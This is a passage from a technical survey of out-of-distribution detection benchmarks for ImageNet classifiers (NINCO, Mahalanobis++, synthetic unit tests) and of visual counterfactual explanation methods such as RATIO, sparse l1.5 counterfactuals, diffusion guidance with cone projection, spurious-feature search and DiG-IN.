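The Mahalanobis detector gave the best result, with the pretrained ViT, but it did worse than plain confidence on 11 of the 26 classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis beat confidence on 22 classifiers, and relative cosine did so on 23. A detector's score on one network is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

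Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped consistently. With its best detector, each of the nine classifiers pretrained this way had a lower rate than any of the twelve without pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in the benefit between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't, which suggests that the networks didn't do better just because they had seen many of the classes during pretraining. More data or higher accuracy was not enough, since the EfficientNet in the table is more accurate than the pretrained ViT.

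Some detection methods ranked differently on NINCO than on the older collections. With the pretrained ViT, ViM ranked first and relative Mahalanobis sixth on the older collections, but on NINCO Mahalanobis ranked first and relative Mahalanobis second. Contamination explains only part of the change. ViM and Mahalanobis tied at 22.4% on the cleaned versions of the older collections, so NINCO's choice of classes must account for the rest.

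Even the best detector failed almost completely on some classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, along with 84% of donuts. The classifier often mistook the fur seals for sea lions, and it mistook the donuts for bagels. The fur seals can be distinguished, since a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K classes labeled 92% of them as fur seals.

### Unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of 400 simple artificial images. They include plain black, white and grey images, single colours, stripes, blobs and several kinds of noise. A broken or covered camera could easily produce such images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in a set. The researchers leave these results out of the average because a total failure on black images would hardly change it.

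The detectors that did best on photographs often did worst on these tests. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image. Plain confidence rejected all of these but accepted 60.5% of images with horizontal stripes. The two cosine methods each failed several tests on only seven classifiers. Mahalanobis with the best ViT passed all 17 tests, but ViM with the same network accepted every white image.

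### Mahalanobis++

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced both the failures on black images and the large differences between networks to the length of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis detector models each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, vectors drawn from such a distribution nearly all have about the same length. In networks such as SwinV2, the actual lengths vary far more, both within and between classes.

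Short feature vectors cause this error. Suppose there are two features, the class means are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the covariance can be ignored. A real image of the first class with unusually strong features, (6, 0), is at a squared distance of 9 from its class mean. A black image activates the network only weakly and might have features (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 6.5 from either mean. The detector would therefore rate the black image as more familiar than the real one.

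The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. In the example, the means become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The real image is now at a distance of 0, and the black image, at about (0.71, 0.71), is at a distance of 0.59.

Müller and Hein tested 44 classifiers. The change lowered the false positive rate, averaged over five outlier collections, for 41 of them. On NINCO, the average rate across all 44 classifiers fell from 53.8% to 42.9%, compared with 54.9% for ViM and 58.9% for plain confidence. The relative version's rate fell to 43.2%. For a SwinV2, the rate on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. On the three networks with reported unit-test results, plain Mahalanobis failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests, and the new version failed none.

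Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the same mix of augmentation and regularisation as the 2023 winner. Their feature lengths already met the Gaussian model's assumptions, so normalising only discarded information. For one of them, it raised the rate on NINCO from 31.3% to 35.7%.

### Near and far outliers

Researchers often report separate results for "near" and "far" outliers, but they disagree about what the words mean. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark suite, near outliers differ from the training data only in what they show, while far outliers also differ obviously in style. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), added NINCO and put it in the near group for ImageNet together with SSB-hard. *OpenOOD v1.5* also reports that near and far are hard to define by meaning when there are 1,000 diverse classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution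 Detection* (2026), which uses the same groups, states that they reflect how hard the images are to detect.

Difficulty is a poor basis for the split because it depends on the classifier. With the Mahalanobis detector, the pretrained ViT accepted none of NINCO's gramophones, while the pretrained ConvNeXt accepted 87.5%. SSB-hard is also difficult partly because it is contaminated, with known objects in 41.6% of the images in its audited sample. A low score on the near group can therefore mean that a detector recognised those objects correctly.

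### Images with both known and unknown objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as out-of-distribution only if it contains no known object. If an unfamiliar main subject were enough, the contamination rates would be lower, and the confident "orange" for the flying fox would be a mistake. The case for the stricter rule is that "orange" is a correct answer for a classifier that has to name something in the picture, and that a test set with half-hidden known objects would penalise future models for finding them.

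NINCO leaves out mixed images, so it is valid under either definition but can't be used to test how a detector handles them. Rozumnyi and colleagues also leave out mixed images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls NINCO reliable because its makers had checked every image for known objects.

### Best results in 2025 and 2026

Müller and Hein report their lowest false positive rate on NINCO, 18.4%, for Mahalanobis++ on a large ConvNeXtV2. EVA02-L reached 18.6% with the same detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues, who are outside the Tübingen group, also found Mahalanobis++ the best of 21 detectors for EVA02-L on NINCO, with a false positive rate of 16.9% and an AUROC of 96.7%. On ImageNet-OOD, another manually cleaned collection with about 31,800 images, NECO came first with a false positive rate of 18.8%.

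The result probably improved from 18.6% to 16.9% because Rozumnyi and colleagues had removed 1,635 foreign or ambiguous images from ImageNet's own validation set, not because the detector was better. Such images tend to get low scores, so they take up part of the 5% of validation images that a detector may reject. Without them, the threshold can be stricter and fewer outliers pass.

They turned 655 of the removed images, from 522 classes, into a new test. They also object that NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector might respond to differences in photographic style instead of content. Their images avoid this problem because people had originally accepted them as ImageNet objects, but that makes the set unusually hard. EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ accepts 65.0% of them as in-distribution, and the lowest rate for any combination of classifier and detector is 64.4%.

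Checking these images also showed that it is hard for people to judge whether an image belongs to no ImageNet class. Earlier annotators had put 474 validation images in this category. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed them using image searches and descriptions from a language model. They confirmed only 205 and found an object from an ImageNet class in 197.

The best result on the new set, 51.2%, came from a vision-language model, which compares each image with written class names. The detector also used a long list of names for things outside ImageNet, many suggested by a language model, and rejected images that matched those names better than the ImageNet names. With the correct names for the 522 foreign classes as the list, the rate fell to 6.0%. The model can evidently tell most of these objects apart, but in practice nobody knows in advance which names to list.

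## Counterfactual images from robust classifiers

An error rate can show that a classifier mistakes donuts for bagels, but not which image features cause the mistake. Hein's group looks for these features by generating visual counterfactual explanations, which are realistic versions of an image, changed as little as possible so that the classifier assigns them to another chosen class. If changing a coral reef into a "white shark" adds cage bars, the classifier probably associates cages with white sharks.

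Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, require that the classifier assign a counterfactual image to the target class with high confidence, that the image look like a real photograph, and that it stay close to the original, for instance by changing the animal and leaving the background alone. A targeted adversarial example is classified as the target class and stays close to the original, but it shows no visible features of that class.

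### Noise or ears

Finding a counterfactual is the same calculation as a targeted attack. Both maximize the probability of the target class over images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. With an ordinary network, the resulting change looks like faint noise, but the network assigns the target class a probability close to 1.

A simplified linear classifier shows why. Suppose it can tell cats from dogs by either of two patterns, each of which separates the classes' scores by 3 points. One is a faint texture, made up of 3,000 pixel values that each differ by 0.01 between the classes and each have a weight of 0.1. The other is the shape of the ears, made up of 50 values that each differ by 0.5 and each have a weight of 0.12. An attacker with an l2 limit of 0.5 can shift the score by 2.7 points through the texture but by only 0.4 through the ears. Adversarial training therefore discourages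 reliance on the texture, since the attack removes almost everything it contributes, while ordinary training does not.

A counterfactual search now has to shift the score by the full 3 points. If the classifier uses the texture, a distance of 0.55 is enough, and each value changes by only 0.01, which is too little to see. If it uses the ears, the distance must be 3.5, and each of the 50 values changes by 0.5, which makes the ears appear in the image.

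### RATIO

Adversarial training has a weakness here, because the network can become very confident about an image of no known class before any features of the target appear. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, therefore combined it with ACET, which lowers the highest confidence near outliers. Their method, RATIO, minimises

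$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert u-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i} -\log p_y(u)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(u)\right]$$

The first term is adversarial training on familiar images $x$. The second trains the classifier to give every class equal probability at the worst point near each outlier $z$. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, $\epsilon_o$ was 1 and $\epsilon_i$ was 0.25 or 0.5. The table gives results in per cent, with AUROC and confidence averaged over several outlier sets.

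| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy (l2, 0.5) | AUROC | Adversarial AUROC (l2, 1.0) | Confidence on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
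| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 33.9 |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 31.9 |

With the smaller radius, RATIO is as robust as adversarial training with the larger one and 2.7 points more accurate on clean images. Training on outliers evidently helps with familiar images too, since ACET reached 52.3% robust accuracy without attacking any of them during training. The paper's explanation is that the network learns to keep its confidence steady when irrelevant details change, and that the additional images reduce overfitting.

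On CIFAR-100, the same version of RATIO had 74.4% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for ordinary training. Its AUROC was 86.9%, five points below Outlier Exposure's. Stronger attacks might lower the adversarial AUROCs, as with other ACET networks.

Counterfactuals made from CIFAR-10 photographs looked much the same with RATIO and with adversarial training at radius 0.5. The counterfactual cats had pointed ears, the deer had antlers and the trucks had wheels. The two methods differed on pictures of no known class, where the adversarially trained network became confident too early. Augustin and colleagues judged these images by eye and did not run a user study.

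### Why the l1.5 norm keeps changes on the object

On ImageNet, a limit on the l2 distance allows changes across the whole picture, including the background, while an l1 limit produces isolated pixels in unnatural colours. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses a norm between the two, the l1.5 distance, which raises the size of each change to the power 1.5, adds up the results and takes the corresponding root.

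Let $w_i$ be the gradient of the target's log-probability for pixel value $i$. If the classifier were linear and no value reached the end of its range, the best change within an $l_p$ limit would be

$$|\delta_i| \propto |w_i|^{\frac{1}{p-1}}$$

For l2 the exponent is 1, so the change is proportional to the gradient. For l1.5 the exponent is 2. Suppose an object covers 5,000 values and the background covers 100,000, and the gradient is ten times as large for each object value as for each background value. With l2, the background gets two thirds of the total change. With l1.5, each object value changes a hundred times as much as a background value, and the background gets only a sixth. As $p$ approaches 1, the whole change goes to the values with the largest gradient.

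Auto-PGD has to project each step back into the allowed set, and no efficient projection exists for l1.5. Boreiko and his co-authors instead adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Each iteration treats the classifier as linear, finds the best point $s$ in the whole allowed set, and moves part of the way there:

$$x^{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,x^k+\gamma_k\,s^k,\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{M}{2+\sqrt{k}}$$

The allowed set is convex, so a weighted average of two of its points stays in the set and needs no projection. The algorithm adjusts $M$ as it runs, so the user doesn't have to tune a step size. With 75 iterations, it reached a higher target probability than any fixed schedule in the comparison.

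The classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity changes. Boreiko and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. A method that hardly alters a real test image would get an excellent FID, so they averaged the FID for test images with the FID for counterfactuals made from outliers. The l1.5 images scored 14.8, slightly better than the l2 images at 15.5, and the l1 images scored 22.6. The larger drawback is that the method needs a robust classifier, and this one has only 57.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

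### Guiding an image generator

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. The 2022 diffusion method adds noise to the original photograph up to the halfway point and then uses the model to remove it. At every step, the method estimates the finished image, passes it to the classifier, and shifts the next step towards higher confidence in the target class and a smaller l1 distance from the original. It rescales the confidence and distance gradients to a standard length so that the same settings work for every image and classifier. The diffusion model was trained without class labels, so any information about the target class has to come from the classifier.

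An ordinary classifier still gives poor guidance. Its noisy gradient produces tiny changes like those of an adversarial example, even with the diffusion model in the loop. The remedy, cone projection, brings in the gradient $w$ of a second, robust classifier. Around the gradient $v$ of the classifier under study lies a cone of all directions within 30 degrees of it. If $w$ is inside the cone, the method uses $w$. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto the edge of the cone, in the direction

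$$u=\cos(30^\circ)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin(30^\circ)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. The direction $u$ consists of 0.87 units of the ordinary classifier's gradient and 0.5 units from the robust helper. A small step along $u$ therefore raises the ordinary classifier's confidence in the target, whatever it does to the helper's. With this change, the method produced counterfactuals for three accurate ImageNet classifiers, a Swin transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet.

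In both 2022 papers, machine learning researchers judged which images looked realistic, showed meaningful features of the target class, and made subtle but understandable changes. The table gives the percentages. Blended Diffusion is an older image-editing method that Augustin and colleagues adapted for the comparison.

| Study | Method | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 18 people | l1 | 23.5 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
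| Sparse, 18 people | l1.5 | 38.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| Sparse, 18 people | l2 | 33.8 | 64.0 | 41.5 |
| Diffusion, 20 people | l1.5, largest limit | 24.6 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| Diffusion, 20 people | Guided diffusion | 34.7 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| Diffusion, 20 people | Blended Diffusion | 52.2 | 38.7 | 31.0 |

Blended Diffusion did well on realism partly because it sometimes left the photograph nearly unchanged. To keep this from affecting the FID, the researchers divided the ImageNet classes into two groups and turned images from each group into classes from the other. Guided diffusion scored 17.6, the l1.5 method 25.6 and Blended Diffusion 27.9. However, all of these comparisons used the robust ResNet-50, which needs no cone projection, so they don't measure the quality of counterfactuals for ordinary classifiers, which guided diffusion was developed to produce.

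### Watermarks, cages and bird feeders

The sparse counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", an apple variety, repeatedly showed something like text. Boreiko and his co-authors looked through the 1,300 training images for that class and found watermarks on 90 of them, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. When they added the iStockphoto watermark to the test images, an ordinary ResNet-50's precision for Granny Smith, meaning the share of images it gave this label that really show the apple, fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. For a much more accurate EfficientNet, it fell from 90.3% to 68.3%. Because this test changes the input directly and measures the ordinary classifiers themselves, it doesn't depend on the counterfactuals being right.

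Counterfactuals for "white shark" often showed a grid, while those for "tiger shark" showed a shark. Many training photographs of white sharks include a diver's cage. Later counterfactuals made with diffusion models added flowers but no bee for the class "bee". Those for "tiger cat" took on a tiger's face because the training images for that class include tigers.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, turned such chance finds into a search of all 1,000 classes. A spurious feature is something that often appears with an object without being part of it. They call it harmful if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. A class's logit is a weighted sum of the network's last-layer features. For each class, they took these weighted features for all training images and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they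 vary most. The logit then splits into one contribution per direction plus a constant:

$$z_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+c_k$$

The rest of the search went as follows:

1. Start from a plain grey image and use Auto-PGD to maximise one contribution $\alpha_l$, for each of the 128 directions with the most variation. This needs a robust network, since an ordinary one would produce noise.
2. Keep the ten resulting images that the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
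3. Show a person these images, the five training images with the largest contribution, and heat maps of the regions responsible.

One researcher checked all the classes in about 13 hours. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. One of the features for "hummingbird" was a bird feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training images.

To test the findings on real photographs, the team searched OpenImages for pictures that contain the feature but not the object. The classifiers labeled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labeled some pictures of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The team collected 75 such pictures for each of 100 of the features. AUROC here measures how well a classifier's probability for the class separates real examples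 of the class from these pictures.

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC | AUROC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 63.0% | 76.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1K | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 91.7% | 92.5% |

The features came from a robust network, but ordinary classifiers rely on them too, which suggests that the training images are the cause. The figures don't show how often an arbitrary photograph of a bird feeder would fool the four classifiers tested, because the collection includes only pictures that at least two of them had already misclassified.

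SpuFix, the repair in the last column, needs no retraining and subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from the logit whenever that contribution is positive. To apply it to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original contribution. The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy and the others lost at most 0.1, but the ordinary networks also gained little from the repair.

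### DiG-IN

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from text, and does not need the robust helper. The method first finds the starting noise and text settings that reproduce the original photograph. It then replaces the class name in the photograph's description, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach". Finally, 20 optimisation steps adjust the noise and text settings to raise the classifier's confidence and keep the background unchanged. To avoid adversarial noise, the method averages the gradient over 16 random crops of the image with a little noise added.

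In a study with 30 participants and 30 image pairs, people rated 76.0% of these counterfactuals as realistic, compared with 40.4% for the 2022 diffusion method. They preferred the newer method's image in 59.5% of cases and the diffusion method's in 18.1%. The study excluded pairs in which either method reached less than 80% confidence, so it measures image quality only where both methods succeeded.

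The same optimisation can search for images on which two classifiers disagree. The team compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with the written class names. CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", waffles as a "waffle iron" and stone bridges as a "steel arch bridge". It made the same errors on real photographs from the web, and it also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

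DiG-IN can miss faults that appear only in images Stable Diffusion can't generate. When the target was the Clumber, a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion didn't recognise the name and generated a person.

### Whose features does the image show?

A realistic counterfactual may contain features that the generator or the robust helper added and the classifier under study ignores. In 2020, the Tübingen group had itself given this reason for avoiding generators, because it wanted the classifier alone to determine which changes were meaningful.

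*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports the angle between the two gradients in cone projection for 100 images. The angle was above 60 degrees in 97.73% of cases, so the method almost always used the mixed direction. The paper concludes that one can't attribute the changes to the explained classifier alone. Such large angles are not surprising, since two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but they mean that a quarter of the squared length of each guidance step came from the helper. This contribution appears to matter a great deal, because in the original tests cones of 15 degrees or less often produced no visible features of the target class.

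A second test used a random classifier, whose gradients carry no meaningful information. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the robust helper still supplied meaningful directions. An explanation of a classifier that has learned nothing should not show convincing features of the target class.

The 2022 diffusion paper partly answers this objection. It reports that replacing the helper with two other robust models changed the images no more than changing the random seed did. This shows that the choice of helper matters little, but not that the features belong to the explained classifier, because three robust models may well produce the same ears.

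DiG-IN removes the helper but gives the generator the name of the target class. This goes against the 2022 paper's principle that class information should ideally come only from the classifier. Augustin and colleagues show that the classifier does influence the result. In one example, replacing the name of one dog breed with another produced an image with 0% confidence in the new breed, and the optimisation raised this to 99%. Four classifiers also led to visibly different images from the same photograph. The best evidence comes from pictures that a classifier had misclassified. Their descriptions already contained the correct class, so changing a name could not help, but the optimisation alone still produced meaningful changes. Even so, none of these examples shows which features the classifier needed and which the generator added because they usually appear with the others.

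Work from 2025 and 2026 treats this as a general problem. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that a realistic change that flips the class can still be an adversarial example, and that most generator-based methods have no safeguard against this. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites earlier work that prioritizes faithfulness to the classifier's decision process over a plausible appearance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends several counterfactuals per image, ideally each changing one concept, so that together they reveal all the features a classifier relies on.

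*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets out three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The image must be realistic, similar realistic images must get the same class, and the change must point straight across the decision boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly for real photographs, so the paper uses substitutes. One is the share of counterfactuals that also change the prediction of a retrained copy of the classifier. This test catches noise that works on only one set of weights, but it can't settle the objection to helpers and generators. Suppose a helper draws a flower, but an invisible pattern changes the first classifier's prediction to "bee". The flower may still change the retrained copy's prediction to "bee", and the counterfactual would then pass the test.
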